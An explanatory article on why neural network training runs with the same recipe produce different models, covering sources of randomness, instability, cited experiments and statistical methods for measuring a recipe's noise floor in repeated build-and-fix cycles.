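# Random variation between neural network training runs and what it does to repeated improvement of AI systems

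## Where chance enters the training of a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Even a small language model has about a billion. Training automatically adjusts the weights until the function does something useful, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Before training starts, the developer chooses the architecture, data, settings and number of steps, which together make up the recipe. A run carries out the recipe once from start to finish and produces one model.

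Training a neural network twice with the same recipe normally produces two models with different weights and some different outputs. These differences are called run-to-run variation. They matter most to people who improve a system by repeatedly training it, finding a flaw, changing something, and training again to check whether the change helped. If the new model is better, the improvement may come from the change or from chance.

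### Weights, loss and the update

The loss measures how wrong the model is on a single example, such as a photograph with the label "cat". It is large when the model's output is far from the label and small when it is close. Training lowers the average loss over all the examples by using the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Changing each weight slightly in the direction opposite to its gradient lowers the loss.

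The standard procedure is stochastic gradient descent. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, write it for one example at a time. In practice developers average over a small batch:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \alpha_k \cdot \frac{1}{b} \sum_{i \in B_k} \nabla f_i(w_k)$$

Here $w_k$ is the list of all the weights at step $k$, and $w_{k+1}$ is the list after the update. $B_k$ is the batch for that step, and $b$ is the number of examples in it. $f_i(w_k)$ is the loss on example $i$ with the current weights, and $\nabla f_i(w_k)$ is its gradient. The step size $\alpha_k$, or learning rate, sets how far the weights move. Training repeats this update many thousands of times.

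The word "stochastic" refers to the batch, which the program picks at random. Using every example at every step would remove that randomness but take far too much computation. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, in *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent*, describes a standard image classifier that trains on 1.28 million photographs in batches of 256. A full run takes 450,000 updates. Using the whole dataset for each update would require 5,000 times as much computation for the same number of updates. Most of that extra work would also be redundant. Bottou and colleagues imagine a training set that consists of ten copies of a smaller one. Its full gradient takes ten times as much computation as the smaller set's but contains no new information. A random batch gives an estimate of the gradient that is right on average, which is good enough for most of training.

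The drawback of random batches is that the path the weights take depends on the order in which examples are drawn. Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and two training examples, whose losses are ½(w − 1)² and ½(w − 3)². The gradients are w − 1 and w − 3. Training starts at w = 0, with a step size of 0.5 and one example per batch. If the first example comes first, the weight moves to 0.5 and then to 1.75. If the second comes first, it moves to 1.5 and then to 1.25. The two runs produce different models from the same data, starting weight and settings. With both examples in every batch, the weight would always move to 1 and then to 1.5.

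Training for more steps doesn't by itself remove the noise from drawing training examples at random. With a constant step size, the weights keep jittering around the lowest point of the loss instead of settling there, so their final values depend on the last few draws. Developers shrink the step size towards the end of training partly for this reason.

A neural network's starting weights have to be random so that its units can learn to compute different things. The units are arranged in layers, and all the units in a layer perform the same kind of calculation with different weights. If they started with identical weights, they would compute identical outputs, receive identical gradients and make identical updates at every step. A layer of 256 units could then do no more than a layer with one unit, as Dive into Deep Learning points out in *Numerical Stability and Initialization*. Random starting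 weights prevent this. They also start each run in a different place, and because the loss of a neural network has many low points, different starts lead to different final weights, as Raschka (2024) notes in *Sources of Randomness*.

### The sources of chance

Starting weights and batches are two of several sources of randomness in training. In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues divide these sources into two kinds. Some are deliberate parts of the algorithm, included because they make training faster or the model better. The rest are by-products of software and hardware built for speed.

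Deliberate randomness comes from a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns one starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed gives the same sequence on the same system. The last column of the table applies when the machine and software also stay the same.

| Source | What differs between two runs | Does fixing the seed remove it? |
|---|---|---|
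| Initialisation | The starting value of every weight | Yes |
| Data order | Which examples share a batch, and when each batch comes | Yes, if the loading software keeps the order |
| Augmentation | The random alterations, such as crops and flips of an image, that add variety to the data | Yes |
| Dropout | Which units the program switches off at a given step, to discourage memorisation | Yes |
| Sampling in reinforcement learning | The answers that the model generates and then trains on | In part |
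| Parallel data loading | The order in which several processes finish preparing examples | No |
| Automatic choice of algorithm | Which of several equivalent calculations happened to be fastest in a trial at the start | No |
| Parallel arithmetic | The order in which the hardware adds up long sums | No |

In reinforcement learning, unlike in the other rows of the table, chance affects the training data itself. A language model writes answers to a task by drawing each token (a word or piece of a word) from a probability distribution. A program or another model scores the answers, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the draws are random, two runs can train on different text from the first step.

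The same kind of random drawing is why a chatbot can answer one question in two ways. That randomness arises when a single finished model is used, and it is separate from variation between training runs. Two models trained with the same recipe can disagree even when each always outputs its most probable answer.

### Why the order of a sum matters

Arithmetic looks like an unlikely place for chance. But computers store most numbers in floating-point form, a kind of scientific notation with a limited number of digits, and nearly every operation rounds its result. The order of additions then affects the total. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a common 16-bit format, with the numbers 65504, −65504 and 1:

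- (65504 + −65504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
- 65504 + (−65504 + 1) = 65504 + −65504 = 0

In the second line, the exact inner sum is −65503. Numbers of that size in this format are 32 apart, so −65503 can't be represented and rounds back to −65504, which loses the 1.

A graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for training, splits a long sum into pieces and adds them in parallel. Different GPUs split the sum differently. Badash and colleagues describe a short multiplication of two lists of numbers that gives 0.0020 on one NVIDIA GPU and 0 on another, though both are working correctly.

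Running a calculation in parallel does not by itself make the result unpredictable. A common explanation says it does, because the threads finish in a different order each time, but most operations in a language model add numbers in a fixed order. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the engineer Horace He repeated one large matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits each time. The exceptions are operations in which each thread adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The article identifies only one that is common in language models, in the backward pass of attention, the part of the calculation that produces gradients. This source of variation is therefore absent when a model answers questions but can be present when it trains.

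The order of additions can also change for reasons other than thread timing. If the batch size, the number of processors or the library version changes, the software may split its sums differently. Horace He sent one prompt a thousand times to a model set to pick the most probable token at every step, and got 80 different answers. They differed because the number of requests the server processed together varied.

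The table has "in part" for reinforcement learning because a seed fixes the draws, but rounding can shift the probabilities behind them. Rounding also causes a second problem in reinforcement learning. Developers often generate the answers with one program and compute the updates with another, and the two programs round differently, so they give the same text slightly different probabilities. In He's experiment on mathematics problems, the model's reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this mismatch, and training went smoothly when the two programs gave identical probabilities. The experiment had only one run per setting, so chance could account for some of the difference.

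Training tends to amplify even a difference in the last digit of a few weights. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing one bit of the starting weights is enough to produce a very different final model.

### What a seed fixes and what it leaves free

On one machine with unchanged software, a fixed seed reproduces the same starting weights, data order, augmentations and dropout. Developers can also use several seeds in one run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), for example, uses one seed for the starting weights and another for the data order, so either can vary while the other stays fixed.

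Training runs can differ even when every seed is fixed. This variation is called nondeterminism, and it can be large enough to matter. Pham and colleagues trained one image classifier 16 times with the same seeds, the same software and the same model of GPU. The 16 models ranged from 77.3% to 80.2% in overall accuracy, and from 38.1% to 90.5% on the single category "camel". These gaps are extreme rather than typical, and the software dates from before 2020, but they show that fixing the seed does not guarantee identical runs. Pham and colleagues also surveyed 901 researchers and practitioners, of whom 83.8% did not know or were unsure that software and hardware add variation of their own. Special software settings can remove much of this variation, but they usually slow training.

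Fixing the seed does even less to make a run repeatable when training moves to different hardware. The manual of PyTorch, a widely used library for training networks, warns in *Reproducibility* (2026) that results may differ between a GPU and an ordinary processor even with identical seeds. One reason is rounding, and another is that the random draws can change. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) notes that one seed gives different random numbers depending on whether the program runs on an ordinary processor, on NVIDIA's GPUs or on Apple's. Conventional data loaders also put the examples in a different order when the number of machines changes.

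Using the same seed to compare two training recipes doesn't ensure that chance affects both runs in the same way. The seed reproduces a sequence of random draws, but a change to the recipe can alter how the program uses them. For example, adding a hundred examples to the dataset will usually change the order of the old examples after shuffling, and adding a layer may change the starting weights of the layers after it.

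### Training stages and checkpoints

Developers train large language models in stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses by far the most data. The model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text, and the result is called the base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or otherwise shapes its behaviour, using example conversations, reinforcement learning or both. Fine-tuning is a broader term for training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. It includes much of post-training, as well as cases such as a hospital adapting a public model to its own records.

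During all of these stages, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Donaghy and colleagues, who built their model so that outsiders could check every step of its pretraining, published one for every 100 steps. To continue a run exactly, the program needs its place in the data, the current state of its random number generator, and any running averages that the update rule keeps, in addition to the weights.

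"Retraining" a model can mean training it from scratch or continuing from a checkpoint. Training from scratch uses new random draws for everything, including the starting weights. Continuing from a checkpoint keeps the effects of earlier draws on the weights, and only the later draws are new. Ten post-training runs from one base model will differ from each other, but they all share the effects of the random draws made in training that base model, so comparing them gives no information about how a second base model would have turned out.

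### The build-and-fix cycle

Suppose a bank trains a model to sort customer messages. The team finds that it often files reports of stolen cards under "general questions" when the customer doesn't use the word "stolen". They add 300 such messages with the correct label and train again from scratch. The old model sorted 70% of messages like these correctly, and the new one sorts 78%. The team keeps the change and looks for the next flaw. This is the build-and-fix cycle, in which a team trains a model, finds a flaw, changes the recipe or the model, then trains and checks again.

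The procedure resembles ordinary debugging, and the resemblance is misleading. A programmer who rebuilds an unchanged program from the same source code, with the same tools, normally gets a program that behaves as before. If she edits one function and the behaviour changes, the edit is the obvious suspect, and parts of the program that don't depend on that function carry on as they were. The bank's team has no such baseline. Had they retrained with no new messages at all, the score would probably have moved anyway. What they observed is a sum:

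new score − old score = effect of the change + (luck of the new run − luck of the old run)

A single retraining gives them the total of 8 points and no way to divide it.

Some failures in this cycle have causes other than chance. The 300 messages may all be worded alike, so that the model fails on other phrasings, or the team may have rewarded the wrong thing. These problems tend to recur from run to run, and handling randomness more carefully won't fix them. Chance can cause three other kinds of failure. In a false improvement, the 300 messages did nothing and the second run came out better by luck. In a repair that does not carry over, the messages did help in that run, but the flaw returns when the team trains the next version with the same messages still in the data. In a regression, the new model recognises stolen cards but misfiles loan enquiries that the old model sorted correctly.

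## Why runs of the same recipe end in different models

Most of the chance events in training are small: a photograph lands in a different batch, or a processor rounds the last digit of a sum differently. But neural network training usually amplifies small differences in weights into large differences in the final model, a tendency researchers call instability. This is why the bank's team can't read the effect of its 300 messages directly from the score.

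### How a small difference grows

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and its loss is ¼(w² − 1)². The loss is zero at w = 1 and at w = −1, with a hump between them at w = 0. The gradient is w³ − w. Two runs start on either side of the hump, at 0.001 and −0.001, with a step size of 0.1. Near the hump, each step multiplies the weight by about 1.1, so the runs separate slowly at first. After 70 steps they are at about 0.6 and −0.6, and they end at 1 and −1. Both final models have a loss of zero, so nobody could tell them apart by their loss.

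How fast two nearby runs separate depends on the curvature of the loss, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weight changes. If $c$ is the curvature, $\alpha$ the step size and $d_k$ a small gap between the runs after $k$ steps, then

$$d_{k+1} \approx (1 - \alpha c)\, d_k$$

At the top of the hump the curvature is −1, so the gap between two runs grows by a factor of 1.1 per step. At either low point the curvature is 2, so the gap between two runs in the same valley shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per step. The early steps therefore determine which low point a run reaches. A nudge of 0.002 at the start can change the result, but once the weight is at 0.6, only a nudge of more than 0.6 can.

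A network with millions of weights has a separate curvature for each direction its weights can move. The gap between two runs grows along any direction where the curvature is negative or so strong that each step overshoots (αc above 2).

A loss is convex if its curvature is never negative. With a small enough step size, the gap between two runs on a convex loss can't grow. Linear models, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs, have a convex loss under standard training. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, compared them with neural networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. They trained linear classifiers that differed at the start by one bit in one weight, the smallest change that a 32-bit number allows. The training paths stayed very close together, and all the final models gave the same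 answers on the test photographs. When a single hidden layer was added between input and output, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs rose from zero to 0.28 percentage points, or to 0.14 points when the layer was convolutional, a type that scans the image with small filters.

### One bit in one weight

For their main experiment, Summers and Dinneen used a 14-layer network that classifies about 90% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. They trained 100 models for each source of chance, varying that source and holding the others fixed. The sources were the starting weights, the data order, augmentation and the nondeterminism of NVIDIA's low-level library. They then did the same for several combinations of these, training 700 models in all.

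The standard deviation of accuracy was between 0.21 and 0.26 points whichever source of randomness varied. Two models from the same group disagreed on about 10.7% of the test photographs, almost regardless of the source. Each model is wrong on about 10% of the photographs, so the two share some of their mistakes but far from all.

The effects were also not additive. If the four sources acted independently, their combined standard deviation would be the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations, or 0.47 points. The measured standard deviation with everything varying at once was only 0.26 points, and a single source alone produced nearly that much variation.

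Summers and Dinneen then looked for the smallest change that would produce the same variation. They picked one weight in the first layer at random, changed it by one bit (for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313) and kept everything else fixed. A hundred such runs had a standard deviation of 0.21 points, and pairs of runs disagreed on 10.6% of the photographs. A very slight change to one weight is therefore enough to produce almost the full amount of variation, which explains why such different sources of chance had such similar effects.

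One pair of runs shows how quickly the difference grew:

| Point in training | Accuracy of the two runs | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| After epoch 1 (one pass through the data) | 25.74% and 25.56% | 0.18 points |
| After epoch 2 | 33.45% and 31.12% | 2.33 points |
| After epoch 3 | 41.27% and 30.85% | 10.42 points |
| End of training (500 epochs) | 90.12% and 90.0% | about 0.1 points |

The gap in accuracy had almost closed by the end. As in the example with two low points, the runs produced different models of about equal quality.

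The result held for a small language model and for a larger classifier trained on ImageNet, a much bigger photograph collection. It was weaker on MNIST, an easy dataset of handwritten digits, where the one-bit change led to disagreement on 0.30% of the images, compared with 0.56% when all sources varied.

### When the outcome is settled

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how sensitive training is at different moments. Their procedure has four steps:

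1. Train a network up to some chosen moment and make two copies.
2. Add a small perturbation of known size to the weights of one copy.
3. Train both copies to the end with identical batches, augmentations and arithmetic.
4. Measure how different the two final models are.

Both copies receive the same random draws after the split, so any growth in the difference between them comes from training itself. One kind of perturbation imitates one extra training step on a random batch, and the other adds random noise to all the weights.

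Distance between the weights is a poor measure of the final difference, because two networks can sit far apart in the same broad valley. Kwok and colleagues mainly used the loss barrier, which is based on blending the two networks. Take a weighted average of their weights, move gradually from one network to the other, and record how far the loss rises on the way:

$$\max_{0<\lambda<1}\; \Big[\, \ell\big(\lambda\theta + (1-\lambda)\theta'\big) - \lambda\,\ell(\theta) - (1-\lambda)\,\ell(\theta') \,\Big]$$

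Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the two lists of final weights, $\ell$ is the average training loss, and $\lambda$ sets the blend. The subtracted terms interpolate linearly between the losses at the two endpoints. A barrier near zero means the networks lie in the same valley. In the example with one weight, the blend halfway between 1 and −1 is 0, where the loss is 0.25. Both endpoints have a loss of zero, so the barrier is 0.25.

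On a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network, changing one weight at the start of training was enough to produce a large barrier. The same perturbations had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through. Halfway through, only very large ones, about a tenth the size of the starting weights, produced any barrier. This steep early drop in sensitivity happened during warm-up, the period at the start of many recipes when the learning rate rises from zero.

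Two networks can have a large barrier between them even if they compute the same function, because the units in a layer can swap places without changing what the network computes. Kwok and colleagues tested this explanation by realigning the units with a standard matching algorithm, but this didn't lower the barriers. A better algorithm might still succeed, but that is unlikely because matching does help somewhat with networks that start from unrelated weights.

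Training was more stable with a warm-up ten times longer, batches four times larger, or a wider, shallower network. It was less stable with weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, or with Adam, a popular update rule that adapts the step size for each weight. Combining the wide network with the long warm-up worked better than either alone but did not eliminate the barrier at the start of training. A developer can reduce instability this way, but only by choosing the architecture and settings for stability rather than quality.

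It is unclear whether the early growth is exponential, as in the one-weight example. In *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025), nearby training paths of a small, fully connected network separated at a steady exponential rate for about 30 epochs. In their larger image classifier, Kwok and colleagues tracked both the distance between weights and the barrier, and neither grew exponentially.

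Another experiment by Summers and Dinneen also seems to conflict with the idea that the outcome is settled early. They trained models identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs, introduced randomness only after that, and still got nearly the full spread in accuracy. But their runs received new random draws at every step from epoch 50 onwards, whereas Kwok and colleagues made a single perturbation and then kept everything identical. The two teams also measured different things. Two models can lie in the same valley, with no barrier between them, and still give different answers on individual examples. Fixing the seeds only for the early part of training therefore does not produce the same model twice.

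### Instability in language model pretraining

The one-bit result doesn't hold unchanged for every language model. Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, repeated the experiment on two small designs that use about the same amount of computation per token. One was dense, so every token passes through all the weights. The other was a mixture of experts, the design behind most of the leading open models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks called experts. Xin measured how far apart the models' next-token probabilities were at the end of training and compared that with the effect of new starting weights.

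| Change at the start | Dense model | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| New starting weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Smallest possible change to one weight | 0.13 | 0.81 |

The dense models also had no measurable barrier between them, so they had stayed in the same valley. These figures are for 32-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, which rounds more coarsely, splitting the work differently among processors moved the dense model 58% as far as changing the starting weights did.

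The router accounts for most of the contrast. It scores the experts for each token and picks those with the highest scores. Sometimes the last expert chosen and the first one rejected have almost equal scores, so a rounding difference can send the token to a different expert. That expert then receives a gradient it would not otherwise have had, and the two runs diverge. At step 16, the routing decisions that differed between runs had typically been several hundred times closer to a tie than the others. By step 128, most decisions differed, including those that had not been close to a tie.

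The runs in this experiment lasted only 1,221 steps and 20 million tokens, so a dense model might drift further in a longer run. Even so, the finding weakens the claim that any disturbance, however small, leads to the full amount of variation. The effect of a tiny difference depends on the architecture and the precision of the arithmetic.

Timing also mattered when Xin changed how the work was split among processors. Making the switch 10% of the way through pretraining changed the final model substantially, while making it at 84% had little effect. A late disturbance has less time to grow, but that probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because almost 200 steps remained after the late switch. At the start of training, a one-bit change had needed only 64 steps to become clearly visible in the predictions.

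Sensitivity to perturbations does not always fall steadily during training. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps. At each of ten checkpoints, they perturbed a copy of the model, then continued training it and an unaltered copy on the same batches. A thousand steps after a perturbation at step 2,000, the two copies disagreed about the most likely next token in 27% of cases. After a perturbation at step 4,000, they disagreed in 1 to 1.5%. The copies' average loss on held-out text never differed by more than 0.06, because most of the changed predictions were ones where the model had given the leading candidates nearly equal probabilities.

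Step 2,000 is 40% of the way through that run, long after the early period that Kwok and colleagues identified in image classifiers. With two other seeds, the most sensitive checkpoints came at steps 1,500 and 3,500, so a developer can't know in advance when a run will be most sensitive. The effect was much smaller when Liu and colleagues took a published checkpoint of a model with 1.5 billion weights and trained it further. Copies of that model disagreed on about 2.3% of tokens.

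They also perturbed the running averages that Adam keeps of past gradients, while leaving the weights unchanged. The runs separated about as much as they did after a change to the weights, so a checkpoint must include those averages as well as the weights for a run to continue exactly.

### Starting from a pretrained model

Fine-tuning is usually far more stable than training from scratch, because a pretrained network is already past the early period in which small differences decide the outcome. In the one-weight example, it starts well down the side of a valley. Kwok and colleagues pretrained image classifiers on one dataset and fine-tuned them on another. Fully pretrained networks were much less sensitive to perturbation than networks that had completed only 0.24% of the pretraining, which behaved more like freshly initialised ones. Moving from a dataset with 100 categories to one with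 10 was also more stable than the reverse.

For language models, more pretraining did not reliably increase stability. Kwok and colleagues took checkpoints of BERT, an older language model, after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps, and fine-tuned each on several language tasks. On two of the tasks, which ask whether one text answers or implies another, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. Fine-tuning checkpoints of OLMo, an open model with over a billion weights, on school mathematics problems gave a similar result. The suggested explanation is that very long pretraining fits the network so closely to its pretraining text that small changes during fine-tuning do more damage, but this remains a guess because no experiment in the study isolates that effect.

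A drawback of stable fine-tuning is that it preserves the effects of chance on the base model. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small language models that differed only in their starting weights and data order. The pretraining text consisted of geometric facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task, computing the angle between two lines that join cities. The fine-tuning examples used cities from either the Americas or the rest of the world, and the test mixed the two groups.

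All 278 models had pretraining losses within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. To separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the base models with 14 different seeds each. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the base model, except for base models near the border between success and failure. When such a capability is missing after fine-tuning, repeating the fine-tuning with new seeds will seldom produce it. Synthetic geography is very different from the work of a commercial assistant, so the size of the gap may not carry over.

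### Which source of chance matters most

Summers and Dinneen found almost no difference between the sources of variation, but later results are mixed. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a Stanford team found that starting weights and data order had nearly equal effects in a language model with 300 million weights. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) found unequal effects in an image generator. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (April 2026), Thomas concluded that the starting weights caused most of the variation in a language model with 163 million weights.

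The table gives the standard deviation of each model's score when only one source varied and when all of them did. FID, a standard score for image generators, compares the statistics of generated and real images. It averaged about 35 here.

| Model | Score | Runs per condition | Starting weights only | Another source only | All sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (2021) | Accuracy, in points | 100 | 0.23 | Data order: 0.25 | 0.26 |
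| 300M language model (2025) | Loss | 5 | 0.0076 | Data order: 0.0072 | 0.0082 |
| Image generator (2026) | FID | 20 to 25 | 0.294 | Data order: 0.221; training noise: 0.336 | 0.438 |
| 163M language model (2026) | Loss | 3 | 0.0121 | Training loop: 0.0087 | 0.0155 |

Small samples probably explain part of the disagreement. Three runs per condition give only a very rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the two sources in the last row had exactly equal effects and the scores followed a normal distribution, a ratio at least as lopsided as 0.0121 to 0.0087 would still turn up about two times in three. Thomas acknowledges that three runs are too few for rigour but calls it "vanishingly unlikely" that the small sample explains the result, a claim this calculation does not support. The near-equal figures for the 300M model come from only five runs, so they are also compatible with either source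 having three times the effect of the other.

The image generator gives somewhat firmer evidence. Standard deviations from 20 to 25 runs have an error of roughly 15%, so the difference between the effects of training noise and starting weights could be chance, and the difference between those of training noise and data order is borderline. The data-order runs were unusual in that most scored almost the same and a few were clearly worse. Reruns with every seed fixed had a standard deviation of only 0.047, so rounding differences produced far less than the full variation here, unlike in the image classifier of 2021.

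The experiments also use similar names for different sources of variation. An image generator of this type learns by removing random noise that the program adds to each training image and redraws at every step. Ordinary classifiers and language models don't have this "training noise". The only random part of the training loop that Thomas names is dropout, so his experiment compares starting weights with dropout and leaves open how much data order matters.

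Changing the data order has a different effect when a model goes through its data many times. The 300M language model went through the same text 16 times, so a new order changed when it saw each passage but not which passages it saw. In the mixture-of-experts runs by Xin, a new data order changed the final predictions about one and a half times as much as new starting weights did. Each run used 20 million tokens from a pool of 120 million, so a new order probably also brought in different text. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives more tentative evidence that data order matters more than starting weights. In its language models with 160 million weights, the influence of different kinds of text over the course of training varied somewhat more with data order.

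The rest of the recipe affects how much the starting weights influence the final model. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers from starting weights of different scales. With plain gradient descent and a low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 85.0% depending on the scale, and training for 5,000 epochs did not remove the gap. With Adam the range was about 4 points, and with a well-tuned version of gradient descent it vanished. The experiment varied the scale of the starting weights, not the random draw at a given scale, so it bears only indirectly on the table. Still, the results make it plausible that starting weights could dominate under one recipe and hardly matter under another.

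The safest way to estimate the noise floor is to vary every source of randomness at once. Changing only the data order would have captured 88% of the full standard deviation in the 300M language model but about half in the image generator.

For some outcomes, the effect of each source of variation may also depend on the other, so it may not make sense to ask which matters most. Yang and Park took ten of their pretraining runs and combined the starting weights of each with the data orders of the others. A run's original performance did not predict how well its starting weights would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other starting weights. The good results came from particular combinations. A team that reuses the starting weights of its luckiest run after adding new training data, which usually changes the order, therefore has no reason to expect another unusually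 good result.

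## Measuring how much runs differ

The most direct way to measure how much luck affects a score is to train with the same recipe several more times and compare the scores. Their standard deviation is the recipe's noise floor, which is how much the score typically varies when the recipe hasn't changed.

### Rerunning the unchanged recipe

The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze everything the developer chooses: the data, settings, software, number of steps, test set and scoring program.
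2. Train the recipe several times, with a new seed for every random number generator. Leave the hardware in its normal mode, so that nondeterminism varies too.
3. Score the checkpoint that the recipe prescribes, usually the last one. Picking each run's best checkpoint by its test score would inflate the scores.
4. Save every model's answer to every test item as well as its total.

The repeats should cover the stages that the team redoes in its build-and-fix cycle. That means all of training if the team trains every version from scratch, and only post-training if it keeps one base model.

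The team can work out four things from the saved answers:

- the average score and its standard deviation
- the disagreement between runs, which is the share of test items on which two models give different answers, averaged over all pairs of runs (ten runs make 45 pairs)
- the same figures for each subgroup that matters, such as a category, a language or a type of customer
- the number of runs that failed outright, for example because the loss jumped and never recovered

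With $R$ runs, scores $x_1, \dots, x_R$ and average $\bar{x}$, the noise floor is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{r=1}^{R}(x_r - \bar{x})^2}$$

Suppose the bank from the earlier example trains its old recipe five times, without the 300 new messages. The models sort 68%, 71%, 74%, 66% and 71% of the stolen-card messages correctly. The average is 70% and the noise floor is 3.1 points. The best and worst runs differ by 8 points, as much as the improvement the team credited to its new messages.

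Five runs give only a rough value for the noise floor. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs between these multiples of the measured one:

| Number of runs | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.5 |

The bank's true noise floor could therefore be between 1.8 and 8.9 points. Three runs that happen to agree are nearly useless for estimating it, because the true spread could still be six times the measured spread.

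The team should count failed runs separately, because averaging one collapsed run with nine good ones gives a mean and standard deviation that describe neither kind. It should decide in advance what counts as a failure, and it should not restart failed runs without reporting the failures. Ten runs without a failure are only weak evidence that failures are rare, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

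### Separating training from answer sampling

Suppose a team trains five models that generate their outputs by random sampling. If the team scores one sample from each model, the spread in scores mixes differences between the models with chance in the sampling. A crossed design separates the two by sampling every model with the same set of generation seeds. The scores form a grid with one row per model and one column per generation seed.

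In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) used this design to study how unsafe pictures in the training data affect an image generator. One recipe used about 8 million images from which they had removed every picture that a classifier flagged as unsafe, and another used data with 1.2% unsafe pictures. They trained five models on each recipe and had each model generate 10,000 images with each of five generation seeds, mostly from prompts that tried to provoke unsafe output. The score is the percentage of generated images that the classifier flagged.

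In the published grids, the row for training seed 42 repeats the column for generation seed 42 figure by figure, probably through a copying slip. Without that row and column, the grid for the filtered data is:

| Training seed | Generation seed 137 | 314 | 789 | 1331 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 | 13.6 | 19.9 | 13.5 | 14.0 | 15.25 |
| 314 | 18.7 | 20.1 | 19.5 | 17.8 | 19.03 |
| 789 | 18.2 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 18.25 |
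| 1331 | 18.9 | 20.1 | 19.3 | 18.7 | 19.25 |
| **Average** | 17.35 | 19.73 | 17.73 | 16.98 | 17.94 |

The analysis treats each score as a sum of four parts:

score = overall average + effect of the training seed + effect of the generation seed + remainder

The row averages have a variance of 3.41. Part of that comes from the remainder, whose variance of 1.80 falls to 0.45 when averaged over four columns. Subtracting 0.45 leaves 2.96, so the standard deviation due to training is about 1.7 points. The same calculation on the columns gives about 1.0 point for the generation seed. Training accounts for 54% of the total squared deviation, generation for 24% and the remainder for 22%. Friedrich and colleagues report 54.5% for training and 23.2% for generation in their full data.

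For the recipe with 1.2% unsafe pictures, the estimated effect of the training seed is zero, and most of the small spread comes from the generation seed. The two recipes differ only in their data, yet one appears to have a much higher noise floor. A team that changes its recipe therefore can't assume that the noise floor it measured before still holds.

One cell in the grid looks wrong. The model with training seed 137 scores about 14% with three generation seeds and 19.9% with the fourth. One model's score on 10,000 images should vary by only about 0.4 points between draws, so an error in generating, scoring or copying is a more likely cause of the six-point jump than chance. The grid is therefore more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence about image generators.

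The design also shows how many measurements are independent. Friedrich and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.7% to 18.8% for the filtered data, which treats all 25 scores as independent even though they come from only five separately trained models. Treating the four model averages in the grid as the independent measurements gives a much wider interval, from 15.0% to 20.9%. This is still below the corresponding interval for the other recipe, 21.4% to 22.0%, so the finding that filtering helps still holds.

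Generating more images from each model can't make up for having few models. With $T$ training runs and $G$ generation seeds, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{G} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{TG}$$

where the three variances belong to training, generation and the remainder. With a single model, the first term stays at its full size however many images the model generates.

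Two runs that agree can also make a recipe look more stable than it is. In a later check, Friedrich and colleagues trained the filtered recipe again with seeds 42 and 137, and both models scored 15.6% on a subset of the prompts. But in the original experiment, the other three training seeds averaged between 18.4% and 19.3%.

An alternative that takes less compute is to remove sampling from the test. *WinDOM* (2026) did this with a model that finds the right place to click on a screen. Three reinforcement learning runs started from the same checkpoint, and each finished model always gave its most probable answer, so the remaining spread came from training. The gap between the best and worst run was 0.4 to 0.9 points, depending on the benchmark. This method works when users also get the most probable answer. If the product samples its answers, the team needs to know how the sampled answers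 vary.

### How much of the spread comes from the test set

A run can also score higher because the test set happens to contain more examples that its model gets right. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, argued that this kind of luck accounts for almost all of the variation in accuracy between runs of ordinary image classifiers, and that the models themselves are about equally good.

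The main experiment trained a small CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times. Accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the 10,000 test photographs into two halves. If some runs were truly better, those that did well on the first half should also have done well on the second. But the top quarter of runs on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second.

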